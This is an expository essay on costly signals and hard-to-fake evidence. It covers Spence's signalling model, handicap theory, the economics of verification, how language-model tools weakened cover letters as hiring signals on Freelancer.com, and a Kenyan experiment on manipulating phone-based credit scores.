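# Costly Signals and Hard-to-Fake Evidence: When a Measurement Can Resist Manipulation

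## What makes evidence expensive to fake

An indicator is something observable that people use to judge something they cannot observe directly. Employers treat a degree as a sign of ability, lenders treat a repayment record as a sign of reliability, and shopkeepers treat the feel of a banknote as a sign that a central bank issued it. These indicators work tolerably well while nobody has a reason to manipulate them. Once a job, a loan or a payment depends on an indicator, some people try to fake it, and its value then depends largely on how much faking it costs them. Economists and biologists worked out most of the theory of these costs between the early 1970s and 1990, in largely separate literatures.

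The faking cost of an indicator is what someone must spend to produce a reading that passes as genuine when the underlying fact is absent. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses the term "fakeability" for nearly the same thing, namely how hard it is to send a signal successfully without performing the action that goes with it. An optimizer is any person, firm or AI system that looks for the least costly way to get a favourable reading. The word does not imply dishonesty. A student who avoids hard courses to protect an average is an optimizer, and so is a company that rewrites its accounting procedures the month before an audit.

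Some facts are harder to measure than ability or creditworthiness because they concern things that did not happen. One is human control, the degree to which an institution's or system's actions would change if people made different decisions. A board can meet, vote and sign without its votes changing anything, and its minutes would look the same as those of a board that governs. Every indicator of human control is therefore indirect, and an institution that wants to appear controlled is in much the same position as an applicant who wants to appear able.

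### Goodhart's law

What happens to a rewarded measure is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist who wrote about British monetary policy in the 1970s. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote the original form, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when people start using it for control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds a point that later retellings often drop. The regularities Goodhart had in mind are real, not spurious, but they depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and a new policy changes those institutions.

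The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to the benchmarks developers use to compare AI models. A developer can raise a benchmark score by training on public data that includes the test items, by reporting results selectively, or by tuning a model toward its raters' preferences. None of these methods requires improving the capability that the benchmark's designers wanted to detect.

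A measure can remain good after it becomes a target, so Strathern's version is too strong if taken literally. Runners have targeted marathon times for more than a century, and those times still measure how fast they run a marathon. Whether a measure stays useful depends on how its error behaves under pressure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical results on this point. These compare the tails of two random quantities, the true goal and the discrepancy between goal and score, where the tail describes how often a quantity takes extreme values. If the goal has the heavier tail, selecting the highest scorers still selects good ones. As the discrepancy's tail grows heavier, further selection on the score becomes useless, and past a certain point it becomes harmful, because the expected value of the goal falls as the required score rises.

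Faking widens the gap between an indicator and what it is meant to measure. If a large false gain is no harder to produce than a small one, fakers will crowd the top of the ranking, which is where the person using the indicator usually looks. Large gaps stay rare when faking is hard. The practical question about any rewarded indicator is therefore how hard it is to produce a false reading, and for whom.

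### Spence's signalling model

Spence (1973) gave the standard answer in *Job Market Signaling*. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant is and may not find out for some time after hiring, so hiring resembles buying a lottery ticket. The employer can, however, see the education that applicants acquire. The basic model assumes, for the sake of argument, that education teaches nothing useful. Education can still inform the employer if it is a costly signal, which is an action that informs because it would cost more to someone who lacks the quality it stands for.

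Suppose that an employer pays 10 more to applicants who appear able. A unit of education costs an able person 1 and a less able person 2, counting time and strain as well as fees. The employer announces that anyone with at least *e* units gets the extra pay. A less able person would spend 2*e* to gain 10, and so stays out if *e* is above 5. An able person spends *e* to gain 10, and so takes part if *e* is below 10. Any requirement between 5 and 10 therefore sorts the applicants correctly. Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, gives the general form:

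prize ÷ (unit cost to the less able) < *e* < prize ÷ (unit cost to the able)

Economists call this separation, because different types send different signals. With a requirement of 4, the less able would pay 8 to gain 10, and everyone would get the education. This is called pooling, because all types send the same signal, and the receiver learns nothing from it. The employer would soon notice that educated recruits were no better than average and would stop paying extra for them. Spence builds this feedback into the definition of equilibrium, which requires the employer's beliefs to match how the people hired on those beliefs turn out.

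Now suppose that a tool does most of the work for everybody, as language models do with written applications, so that each unit of the signal costs 0.5 for both types. The less able stay out only if the requirement is above 20, and the able take part only if it is below 20. No requirement can separate the two groups, so the employer cannot solve the problem by raising it.

If a tool instead halves both costs, the able pay 0.5 per unit of education and the less able pay 1, so any requirement between 10 and 20 separates the two groups. Employers have to ask for twice as much education, but they learn the same thing as before. With the prize fixed at 10, the cases compare as follows.

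| Unit cost to the able | Unit cost to the less able | Requirements that separate | Least the able must spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 to 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 to 20 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | no amount suffices |
| 0.1 | 2 | 5 to 100 | 0.5 |

A signal is hard to fake when it costs more for people who lack the quality it is meant to show. The general condition, called single crossing, is that each additional unit of the signal must cost the able less than it costs the less able, at every level. With education as the signal, each type of person has a curve through all the combinations of education and pay that leave them equally satisfied. The able person's curve is flatter, because a smaller rise in pay makes up for another unit of education, so the two curves cross exactly once. Whether the condition holds depends on both the signal and the quality. As Spence notes, the same credential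 may inform employers in one line of work and be useless in another, because the cost of getting it is related to one kind of ability but not another.

Single crossing is necessary for separation but does not guarantee it, because the indicator must also be available at a level in the right range. Spence's counterexample is education that comes only in lumps. With the numbers above, if applicants can acquire only 4 units or 12, then 4 costs too little to keep out the less able, and 12 costs the able more than the prize is worth.

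An indicator's long use is weak evidence that it works. An employer can require a credential for years without learning anything from it about applicants' ability. If employers assume that people without the credential are less able, and it is easy enough to get, everyone may find it worth getting. Recruits then turn out to be average, as employers expected, and the assumption about people without the credential is never tested because none of them apply.

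Signalling can also be wasteful. In Spence's original numbers, the less able produce 1 and the able produce 2, and an education requirement of *y* costs them *y* and *y*/2 respectively. If the two groups are equal in size and nobody signals, everyone earns the average of 1.5. Separating them requires *y* to be above 1, so the able end up with less than 1.5 after paying for their education, and the less able earn 1. Everyone is worse off than without signalling, although each person has acted sensibly. A stricter requirement increases the waste without improving the sorting.

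Spence's later survey compares a world where education only signals ability with one where it creates ability and one where employers use it to ration a fixed number of good jobs. To an outside observer, the records of schooling and pay can look the same in all three. Telling them apart requires knowing what people would have produced with different schooling or a different job. Interventional tests, which change an input on purpose, are meant to uncover this kind of fact.

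### Handicaps and indices

Biologists studying animal displays came to the same question. A peacock's train attracts mates, apparently because it indicates the bird's health, yet every male, healthy or not, would gain from a large one. In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that the train is reliable because it makes survival harder, so a male that survives with one has passed a test. Zahavi called this the handicap principle and later extended it to all animal signals and to signals between the cells of a body.

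In *The Handicap Principle*, a critical history, Penn and Számadó (2019) distinguish Zahavi's original 1975 idea from an argument he published in 1977. In the later argument, males adjust the size of their display to their condition, and a display of a given size is a greater burden for a weak male than for a strong one. This argument doesn't require the display to be wasteful. It is close to Spence's argument, with plumage in place of education.

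In 1990 the biologist Alan Grafen turned the 1977 version into a mathematical model. He assumed that a male's display can depend on his quality, that females see only the display, and that the same display harms low-quality males more. In the stable outcome, better males display more and females infer quality correctly. An extra unit of display must therefore harm better males less, which is single crossing again. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right and that any trait that signals quality "must be a handicap". Most biologists accepted this, and the handicap principle spread to textbooks and then to writing about human generosity, monuments and religious ritual.

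An index, by contrast, is a signal tied to a quality by a physical or logical constraint, so that nobody can produce it without having the quality. The standard examples are the calls of toads and red deer, whose sound depends on the caller's body size. The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper argued that such signals need no handicap to explain them, since a small toad is physically unable to sound large. Spence, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, uses "index" more loosely for any attribute that a person cannot alter, such as age, whether or not it is related to ability.

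It can be hard in practice to tell which kind of signal one is looking at. Some researchers held that weak stags are physically unable to keep up the roaring of strong ones. Others replied that weak stags could do it, but that it would reduce their survival too much. Penn and Számadó suspect that this reply confuses a physical mechanism with its evolutionary consequences, and they recommend calling such traits "putative" indices until someone demonstrates the physical constraint. Spence gives a similarly borderline human case. Owning a house could in principle be a signal to lenders, but hardly anyone would buy one just to get a better loan, so lenders can treat ownership as though it were unalterable.

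The distinction between costly signals and indices matters to anyone who expects a capable adversary. A costly signal loses its value gradually as faking it takes fewer resources, and the person relying on it may notice the decline. An index offers no similar decline to watch, because it is fully reliable until an optimizer finds a way around the constraint. After that, faking the index is only as difficult as using the workaround.

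### Whether honest signallers have to pay

Penn and Számadó argue that the relative cost of cheating keeps signals honest. The cost that an honest animal incurs at equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. In their view, biologists testing the handicap principle therefore spent decades measuring the wrong quantity, the energy that animals spend on displays, on the reasoning that honest signallers should bear heavy costs.

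In the last row of the table above, the able pay 0.1 per unit and the less able pay 2, so a requirement just over 5 units separates them. Meeting it costs the able only about 0.5 for a prize of 10. The requirement would still separate the two groups if the able paid nothing, because the less able would have to spend more than the prize is worth.

In a model of animal contests by the biologist Magnus Enquist, which Penn and Számadó describe, even signals that have no cost can be honest. Weak and strong animals compete for food, and each can give a "strong" call or a "weak" call. A weak animal that gives the strong call scares off other weak animals and gains food, but sooner or later it also gives the call to a strong opponent and gets a real fight. If the expected injury outweighs the food gained by bluffing, weak animals call honestly.

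A signal can also be honest because some signalers gain more from it than others. A hungry chick gains more from a mouthful of food than a fed one does, so begging can reveal which chick is hungry even when it burdens both equally.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, give the general result. A signaller asks a receiver for an amount *z* of some resource and gets a benefit *B*(*z*) from it. Signalling adds another term *T*(*z*) to the signaller's fitness. Earlier writers called this term the cost function; Számadó and colleagues call it a trade-off function, since it need not be a cost. For honesty the sum *B* + *T* must have its peak at *ẑ*, the amount that the receiver does best to give to a signaller of that quality. Near *ẑ*, every function that achieves this has the form

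*T*(*z*) = *D* − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

where *ε* is a positive number. The term in (*z* − *ẑ*) cancels the gain from asking for slightly more than the honest amount. The squared term ensures that *ẑ* is a peak and not a trough. *D* is what signalling adds to or takes from the fitness of an honest signaller, and neither condition involves it. It can be a loss, or zero, or even a gain, in which case the signal would benefit the sender whatever the receiver did.

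Defenders of costly signalling have mostly accepted this result. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, a 2018 extension of Grafen's model, accepts that low-cost honest signals can be stable if faking costs enough or gains little enough. In this model, each animal has a trait size that would suit it best if unobserved. If departures from that size are very harmful, or if the size rises steeply with quality, honest animals stay almost exactly at their own best size and their signalling costs approach zero. On this view, a single theory covers both handicaps and cost-free cues, and it still deserves the name "costly signalling" because potential costs unify it.

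Biologists still disagree about whether extravagant displays are wasteful and, less interestingly, about what to call things. Both sides agree that for a signal to work as evidence, the faker has to bear the cost. Penn and Számadó seem right that waste by honest signalers adds nothing, and outside biology it does some harm. Rosenstock observes that expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success. A firm that spends heavily to prove its good conduct can lose its market to one that doesn't and go out of business, which also eliminates the proof.

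*Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) distinguishes a person's natural score, which an undisturbed measurement would give, from the measured score that the person submits. Submitting the natural score is free, but submitting any other score has a cost. That cost may be trivial, as with an unsupported statement, or prohibitive, as with a document that cannot exist unless the claim is true, but it is often somewhere in between. For example, families give false addresses to get children into popular schools, and doctors put patients on more intensive treatment to move them up the waiting list for an organ.

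In the model, the cost of a false score depends on the true score and on personal traits, such as skill at gaming or discomfort with lying. If people differ a good deal in how easily they cheat, a high score may reflect a talent for cheating. Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by changing how they use the evidence rather than the evidence itself. Under a strategyproof rule, for example, no participant gains by reporting falsely, whatever the others report.

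### Checking, and when faking pays

A modeler can simply assume a cost that falls only on fakers, but in practice somebody usually has to create it. This is commonly done by verification, which means checking a claim by inspection, audit or test, at a cost to the checker. In *How online misinformation works*, Marsili (2025) distinguishes the cost of producing a signal, such as a peacock's tail, from the cost that follows when others find the signal to be false. Some male sparrows have patches of plumage that advertise their ability to win fights. When other birds discover that a patch is misleading, they harass, fight or exclude the bearer, and biologists think this punishment stops deceptive patches from spreading.

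The decision facing a faker comes down to one inequality. Let *G* be the gain from a fake that passes, *F* the penalty for one that fails, *c* the faking cost, and *p* the detection rate, meaning the probability that the checker catches a given fake. The faker keeps *G* with probability 1 − *p*, pays *F* with probability *p*, and spends *c* either way. Faking pays when

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pF* − *c* > 0

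and rearranging gives the detection rate at which it stops paying:

*p* = (*G* − *c*) ÷ (*G* + *F*)

With a gain of 100, a penalty of 200 and a faking cost of 5, the required detection rate is 95 ÷ 300, or about 0.32, so catching one fake in three is enough to make faking unprofitable on average. If failed fakes are discarded without penalty, the required rate rises to 0.95.

| Gain | Penalty | Faking cost | Detection rate needed |
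|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 5 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 200 | 50 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 900 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 0.95 |

When faking costs little and penalties are substantial, reducing the cost further barely changes the detection rate needed to deter faking. Cutting the cost from 5 to 0 raises that rate only from 0.32 to 0.33. Without a penalty, an optimizer can keep trying, because even at a detection rate of 0.9 each attempt brings in 10 on average and costs 5.

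The detection rate is the chance that somebody checks a claim multiplied by the chance that the check catches a fake. Suppose the required rate is about 0.32. If checks catch 80 per cent of the fakes examined, about 40 per cent of claims must be checked. If they catch half, about 63 per cent must be checked. If they catch only 30 per cent, even checking every claim leaves the faker with an expected profit of 5, so no frequency of checking will deter faking. A better forger therefore does more damage to a system of checks by making fakes more convincing than by making them more cheaply.

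One could respond with heavier penalties. If every claim is checked but the checks catch only one fake in ten, a penalty of 850 would restore deterrence against a gain of 100. But checks also reject some genuine claims. If 2 per cent of genuine claims fail, each honest claimant faces an expected loss of 19 from the lost prize and the undeserved penalty, and some will stop applying. Penalties also work only when someone can be blamed and has something to lose. People who expect a penalty often arrange to be able to deny responsibility. Marsili gives the example of reposting a false claim online, which spreads it about as well as writing it would but lets the person say they only passed it on.

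Economists have studied the checker's side of the problem since 1979, when Robert Townsend analysed a lender who must pay to find out what a borrower has earned. The best contract in that setting looks like ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender investigates only if the borrower fails to pay. Later work allowed random audits and then studied settings without monetary transfers. *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (Chen, Hu and Yang, 2022) uses a model without transfers that Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman introduced in 2014. Someone has a single good to give away, such as a research grant, and there is one candidate, who wants it regardless of its value in their hands. The giver can pay to check the candidate's claim. Checks are perfect and there are no fines, so the worst penalty for lying is not getting the good.

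In this model, candidates tell the truth only if a truthful report is at least as likely to win the good as a false report is to win it unchecked, because a lie succeeds only when nobody checks it. A candidate who would get nothing by telling the truth will therefore lie unless the giver checks every claim that leads to an award. If checking is expensive relative to what it would reveal, the giver's best policy is to award the good without checking. Otherwise, it is to check every claim high enough to justify both the good and the check, and refuse the rest. This agrees with the inequality above, where the required detection rate is 1 when the penalty and the faking cost are both zero.

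Under the second form of the policy, candidates tell the truth because they know they will be checked, so the giver keeps paying for inspections that never catch anyone. An administrator might reasonably propose ending the inspections to save money, but lying would then become profitable. Inspections that could not detect lies would also catch no one. The number of fakes caught therefore cannot show whether inspections are deterring lies or failing to detect them.

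### Where faking costs come from

In practice, evidence is hard to fake for four main reasons, and many indicators rely on more than one. The most common is effort. A degree, a careful letter or a long record of steady behaviour takes work, and it is informative as long as that work is harder for people who lack the quality being measured. Tools that do the work for everyone remove that difference in difficulty.

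Scarce materials can also make evidence expensive to fake. A forger may need a paper, pigment or printing press that few suppliers sell. This protection lasts until somebody finds a substitute that the receiver cannot distinguish from the original.

Evidence can be hard to fake because forging it requires solving a computationally hard problem, one for which every feasible method takes an impractical amount of computation. A person who holds the right secret number can solve the problem in a moment, while a forger without it could not finish in a lifetime. This is close to the case that Számadó and colleagues describe, in which honest parties bear almost none of the cost and it falls on the faker.

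The remaining deterrent to faking is the risk of getting caught. It can protect an indicator that is very easy to fake, but only if a checker can still tell real evidence from fake and the faker has something to lose.

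## Job applications after language models

A cover letter written for a particular job used to give an employer information that a general letter did not. The applicant had to read the advertisement, work out what the employer wanted and connect that to their own experience. Anyone can claim to be reliable, so the words proved little, but the effort was easier to justify for someone who found such thinking easy or had a good chance of doing the job well. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce a similar letter in seconds. The effort needed to fake this one signal fell sharply within a few months. This is a useful natural experiment, but an imperfect one, because the same tools also changed the work that employers were hiring people to do.

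### The price of a tailored letter

The most detailed evidence comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which drew 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They split the sample at 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

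A language model scored how customised each proposal was by comparing it with its job post on nine criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Five criteria concern the particular job, such as whether the worker has read the details and understands how complex the task is. The other four are generic, such as clear English and a professional tone. The job-specific criteria count double, but they drop to zero if the proposal is nearly identical to another by the same worker. The final score runs from 0 to 18. In a small validation sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

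Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more customised raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. Galdin and Silbert found that employers paid for the job-specific part of the customisation score, but found no clear sign that they paid for the generic part. This suggests employers wanted evidence of attention to their job, not just good writing.

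The platform's click records show that workers spent an average of about a minute and a half between opening a job post and applying. The same worker's applications scored higher when the worker spent longer on them, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Such a short time may still have separated workers because the expected reward was also small. An average application brought in about $1.60 in expected pay, given 29 applicants per job, an average winning bid of $113 and a hiring rate of about 41 per cent in the model described below.

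Galdin and Silbert's later comparison uses jobs posted after late March 2024. By then, raising a proposal's customisation score by one standard deviation helped an applicant as much as lowering the bid by $14.85, and the score no longer predicted whether a hired worker would do well. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool scored 11.88 on average, compared with 5.16 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, those that workers spent more time on tended to score lower.

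The letters' scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they learned less about the worker from the difference. Time spent on an application still predicted a good result, but employers could not see that time and could no longer infer it from the text.

### A simulated market without the signal

These comparisons do not show who lost work as a result, because AI may also have changed what workers could do and which jobs employers posted. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a structural model, which derives people's behaviour from explicit assumptions about their aims and information, and fitted it to data from before ChatGPT.

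Each worker in the model knows two private facts: their ability and the lowest payment that would make the job worth taking. The worker chooses a bid and an amount of effort *e* to put into the proposal. With ability *a*, that effort costs

*C* = *e*² ÷ (2 exp(*a*))

so each additional bit of effort costs an abler worker less, as Spence's model requires. Effort raises the customisation score, with some random noise. The employer sees the score, the bid, and facts such as reputation and country, then hires whoever offers the best expected value, or nobody.

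Galdin and Silbert estimate each worker's ability and minimum payment from data on bids, effort and hiring decisions. They assume that each worker chose the best available bid and effort, then solve for the ability and minimum payment that would make those choices best. The correlation between the customisation score and estimated ability is 0.55. Reputation, country and arrival time together explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. More able workers also tend to need slightly higher pay.

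A simulation of the same market removes the written signal, so workers compete only on price and employers judge ability from group averages. Employers then hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. These two changes are simulated, not observed on the platform. Average wages fall by 5 per cent and workers' total gains by 4 per cent, while employers gain slightly because lower pay more than offsets weaker hires. The combined gains of workers and employers fall by only 1 per cent.

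The result depends heavily on the model's definition of ability, which Galdin and Silbert infer partly from the effort people put into proposals. The simulation therefore shows how much sorting employers would lose if proposal-writing had revealed ability in the way the model assumes. The link between effort and five-star ratings gives that assumption some independent support. The simulation also assumes that employers have no new source of information, although real employers can look for one.

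### What employers did when the tool arrived

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studies what happened on the same platform when it introduced its letter-writing tool on 19 April 2023. Every worker on a sufficiently expensive membership plan got the tool that day, without advance notice, while workers on cheaper plans did not. Employers could not see who had it. The paper measures tailoring more simply, by how much the distinctive words in a letter overlapped with those in the job post.

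Their difference-in-differences design compares the change in letters among workers who gained access with the change over the same period among those who did not, so anything that affected both groups equally cancels out. But OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much better general model, a month before the platform's tool appeared. Cui and colleagues have to assume that any difference in GPT-4's effect on the two groups had levelled off by then.

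On that assumption, access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using the tool raised it by about 1.3. Workers whose earlier letters had been more generic gained more, so the tool narrowed the gap in tailoring that employers had relied on. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by about 5 per cent, but this estimate failed the paper's robustness checks.

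The study's best-known figure, a 52 per cent fall in the association between tailoring and callbacks, comes from a separate comparison of the whole market before and after the launch. In the same comparison, the association between tailoring and job offers disappeared. There was no control group, because the increase in letters affected every employer, so GPT-4 and general publicity about AI may account for part of the fall. However, the timing suggests that the tool played a role, because the decline appeared in the first month after launch and persisted.

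Letters written without the platform's tool lost value too. Their association with callbacks fell by 36 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for letters written with it. Some applicants who didn't use the tool probably used ChatGPT, but others presumably wrote every word themselves, and employers still gave their letters less weight. Employers who had hired on the platform before reacted more strongly than those who had not.

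Employers also gave more weight to work history. The association between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the platform calculates from past jobs and reviews, rose by 22 per cent. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs filled or completed. This is consistent with the simulation, which removes the signal completely and allows no substitute, whereas the real market had lost about half of the signal and had been adjusting for five months. A stable completion rate also does not show whether the best available workers did the jobs.

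Job applications can sometimes become more informative when they are easier to write. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) ran experiments in hiring and start-up investing. They found that applicants' access to ChatGPT lowered evaluators' accuracy by 4 to 9 per cent, but raised it for applicants from non-English-speaking countries. A plausible explanation is that clumsy English had been hiding good candidates, and ChatGPT removed it. The effect depends on how much the tool changes experts' applications compared with those of non-experts.

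### When the tool's seller responds

These studies take the writing tool as given. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) adds the company that designs and prices it. The model is purely theoretical, and two of its results are counterintuitive.

Applicants are either strong or weak, and each knows which. They can produce an "artifact", such as a letter, with or without AI. They can also give evidence that is harder to fake, such as a supervised work trial, which AI cannot do for them. The employer can offer only a limited amount of trial work and cannot see who used AI.

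For a strong applicant to stand out, copying everything they do must cost a weak applicant at least as much as being taken for strong is worth. Strong applicants do the trial first, because that is where their cost advantage is greatest, and the letter has to make up the remainder. If Δ is the gain from being taken for strong, *Q* is what the full trial costs a weak applicant, and *m* is a weak applicant's cost per unit of letter, the amount of letter needed is

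*q* = (Δ − *Q*) ÷ *m*

A better tool lowers *m* and so raises *q*. Suppose the gain is 10 and the trial accounts for 4 of it, leaving 6 for the letter. The tool is sold at its running cost, and it cuts a weak applicant's unit cost by a quarter and a strong applicant's by a tenth.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Weak applicant's cost per unit of letter | 2 | 1.5 |
| Strong applicant's cost per unit of letter | 1 | 0.9 |
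| Units needed to stand out | 3 | 4 |
| What the strong applicant spends on the letter | 3 | 3.6 |

Each unit of output is cheaper for everyone with the tool, yet the strong applicant spends more in total and the employer learns the same thing it would have learned without the tool. In one of Vaccari's examples, a seller improves a tool and the output needed to stand out rises from 0.458 to 0.535. The seller profits from making the tool better for weak applicants, even though they buy none of it, because strong applicants then have to buy more.

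The second result is that strong applicants buy less assistance when the trial is longer, because they have less to prove in the letter. If the trial is long enough, the seller may earn more by designing and pricing the assistance for weak applicants instead, so that they can match what strong applicants write by hand.

In Vaccari's example, 95 per cent of applicants are strong, and being taken for strong is worth 1. If no rule requires the employer to offer a trial, the seller serves strong applicants and the employer can tell the two groups apart. If a rule requires a trial that would cost a weak applicant 0.9, the seller serves weak applicants instead, and everyone does the full trial and submits the same letter. Weak applicants do the trial because being taken for an average applicant, when nearly all are strong, is worth 0.95 to them. Strong applicants would gain only 0.05 by standing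 out, and a slightly better letter would not set them apart, because small improvements are easier for a weak applicant using the tool than for a strong one working by hand. The employer now does more checking and cannot tell which 5 per cent are weak.

The example shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. It involves a single seller and a minimum imposed by someone other than the employer, since an employer who foresaw the outcome would not choose to pay for the extra capacity. The danger is in adding substantial verification that is still insufficient by itself. If the trial alone is burdensome enough to cancel out what a weak applicant would gain from being taken for strong, the letter becomes unnecessary and the problem disappears.

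### Evidence of care and intent

Employers also read a tailored letter as a sign that the applicant wants this job in particular. In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) use "mental proof" for any observable act that certifies a fact about someone's mind, such as what they intend, value or understand. They argue that AI weakens such proofs because it reduces the effort that thinking takes.

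One kind of mental proof is costly signalling. Each person has only one brain, so attention is scarce, and giving it to somebody suggests that they matter. As with the begging chicks, the signal can work even if it takes everyone the same effort, as long as some gain more from it than others. If a thoughtful letter takes an hour, only people who value the result at more than an hour of their time will write one, but if it takes ten seconds, people who hardly care will send one too.

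The other kind of hard-to-fake evidence comes from cryptography, where a proof of knowledge is a procedure that someone with the knowledge can always pass and someone without it almost never can. Technical interviews work roughly this way. A good answer to an obscure question is evidence of wider knowledge because people normally need that knowledge to give one, but a candidate reading from a chatbot may have none.

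A sincere apology has to show both that the offender understands what went wrong and that they cared enough to think it through. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite an experiment by Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher in which people found apologies less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling and grammar had no such effect.

The Freelancer.com data partly support the argument. Workers who put more time into an application still did better work after ChatGPT's release, but their letters no longer showed that effort. Employers may still see some evidence of effort, however. Cui and colleagues found that most workers submitted the tool's draft within a minute. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, an increase of about two-thirds of the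 average rate for such letters. Workers may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing may not have caused the difference.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo also concede that society may be better off without some of these signals. Spence's original model allowed for signalling that leaves everyone worse off, and few people value writing cover letters for its own sake. Whether losing these signals matters depends on what replaces them.

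### What the replacements cost

One objection is that employers will use other evidence instead. Employers on Freelancer.com did so quickly, shifting towards work history. The objection looks largely right for short jobs filled from a pool of experienced workers.

A reputation score is weaker as an answer to the mental proof argument, because it describes how someone treated earlier clients and doesn't show whether they read this client's job post. It may also be a poor guide to the ability that letters used to reveal, if Galdin and Silbert are right that reputation and the other visible facts explain little of that ability.

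Workers also need a first job before they have any work history to show. In Galdin and Silbert's sample from before ChatGPT, 71 per cent of the workers who applied had never been hired on the platform. More than a quarter of workers bid as though they would have paid to get the job, which Galdin and Silbert attribute to the value of building a reputation. New workers can therefore get hired by bidding low, but only if they can afford to. Cui and colleagues warn that the shift may favour established workers, although they do not measure how newcomers fared.

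The same applies outside online marketplaces. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give the example of a student in a country without a working accreditation system, who might once have won a professor's help with a thoughtful e-mail. A student at a well-known university has other ways to establish credibility.

Supervised trials are fairer to newcomers, but they take up a supervisor's time. In Galdin and Silbert's data from after ChatGPT's release, the average coding job attracted 63 applications, and employers seriously considered about 17 of them. Supervising each of those 17 applicants for half an hour would take more than eight hours, for a job paying about $108. Trials make sense for long appointments, but in low-paying markets they make sense only for the last few candidates.

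*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) models the best hiring rule when applicants differ in how easily they can polish their materials. It assumes that, among people with the same record, skill at polishing is unrelated to skill at the job, so a good letter may come from a good worker or a good polisher. As differences in polishing skill grow, a good letter increasingly reflects polishing rather than job skill, and even the best possible rule approaches one that uses only credentials and work history.

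For cases short of that limit, Qian and Yu propose two tracks. Applicants with strong records get in without submitting anything extra, while some who would otherwise miss out can submit a report that must meet a demanding standard. The standard keeps out weak candidates even if they are excellent at polishing, but only people who are both good at the job and unusually good at polishing can pass. A capable newcomer who is bad at presentation still fails, and the share of places filled through reports shrinks as applicants differ more in polishing skill. They also describe a related model by Itai Ashlagi and colleagues, in which a fairly cheap intermediate assessment gives inexperienced applicants another chance to show they are a good match.

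Employers may keep asking for letters long after they have stopped affecting hiring decisions, because applicants do the work of writing them. In one of Qian and Yu's examples, that effort offsets nearly all of the job's value to the people who get it. If employers dropped the requirement, they would hire the same people and save them the effort.

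## Scoring people by their phone use in Kenya

A first-time borrower has no repayment record to show a lender. Digital lenders in Kenya and elsewhere therefore look at how applicants use their phones. An app records calls, texts and other activity, and a statistical model turns the record into a credit score. By 2018, about 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding. But phone use is easy to change, and a borrower who learns that outgoing calls raise the score can make more of them.

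Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured what such changes cost people and designed scoring rules that account for those costs. They ran a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so their app paid people based on its prediction of their income, intelligence or another trait.

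### Measuring the cost of each behaviour

The app recorded more than 1,000 statistics about each phone and gave its owner a new "challenge" every week. In control weeks the payment did not depend on phone use, so the researchers could observe each person's natural behaviour. In other weeks the app paid for one specific behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers chose both the behaviour and the price at random. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists six possible prices for each behaviour, two of them negative, so some people lost money by doing more of it. Because the prices were random, people offered a high price were otherwise similar to those offered a low one, and any systematic difference in their behaviour was due to the price.

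People responded most strongly when the task was easy. An extra cent per text led them to send about 25 more texts a week, while an extra cent per person called in working hours raised the number of people they called by only 0.5. The estimate for texts is imprecise, with a standard error of 16, but the data as a whole clearly reject the hypothesis that nobody responded.

Björkegren and colleagues used these responses to estimate a cost *c* for each behaviour, assuming that changing it by *d* units costs *cd*²/2, so doubling the change quadruples the cost. The estimates imply the following costs for a typical person.

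| Ten more per week of | Cost in US cents |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 1.8 |
| Texts received | 1.9 |
| Calls made | 24 |
| Calls received | 56 |
| Texts sent on the day with the fewest | 152 |
| Different people who text you | 302 |

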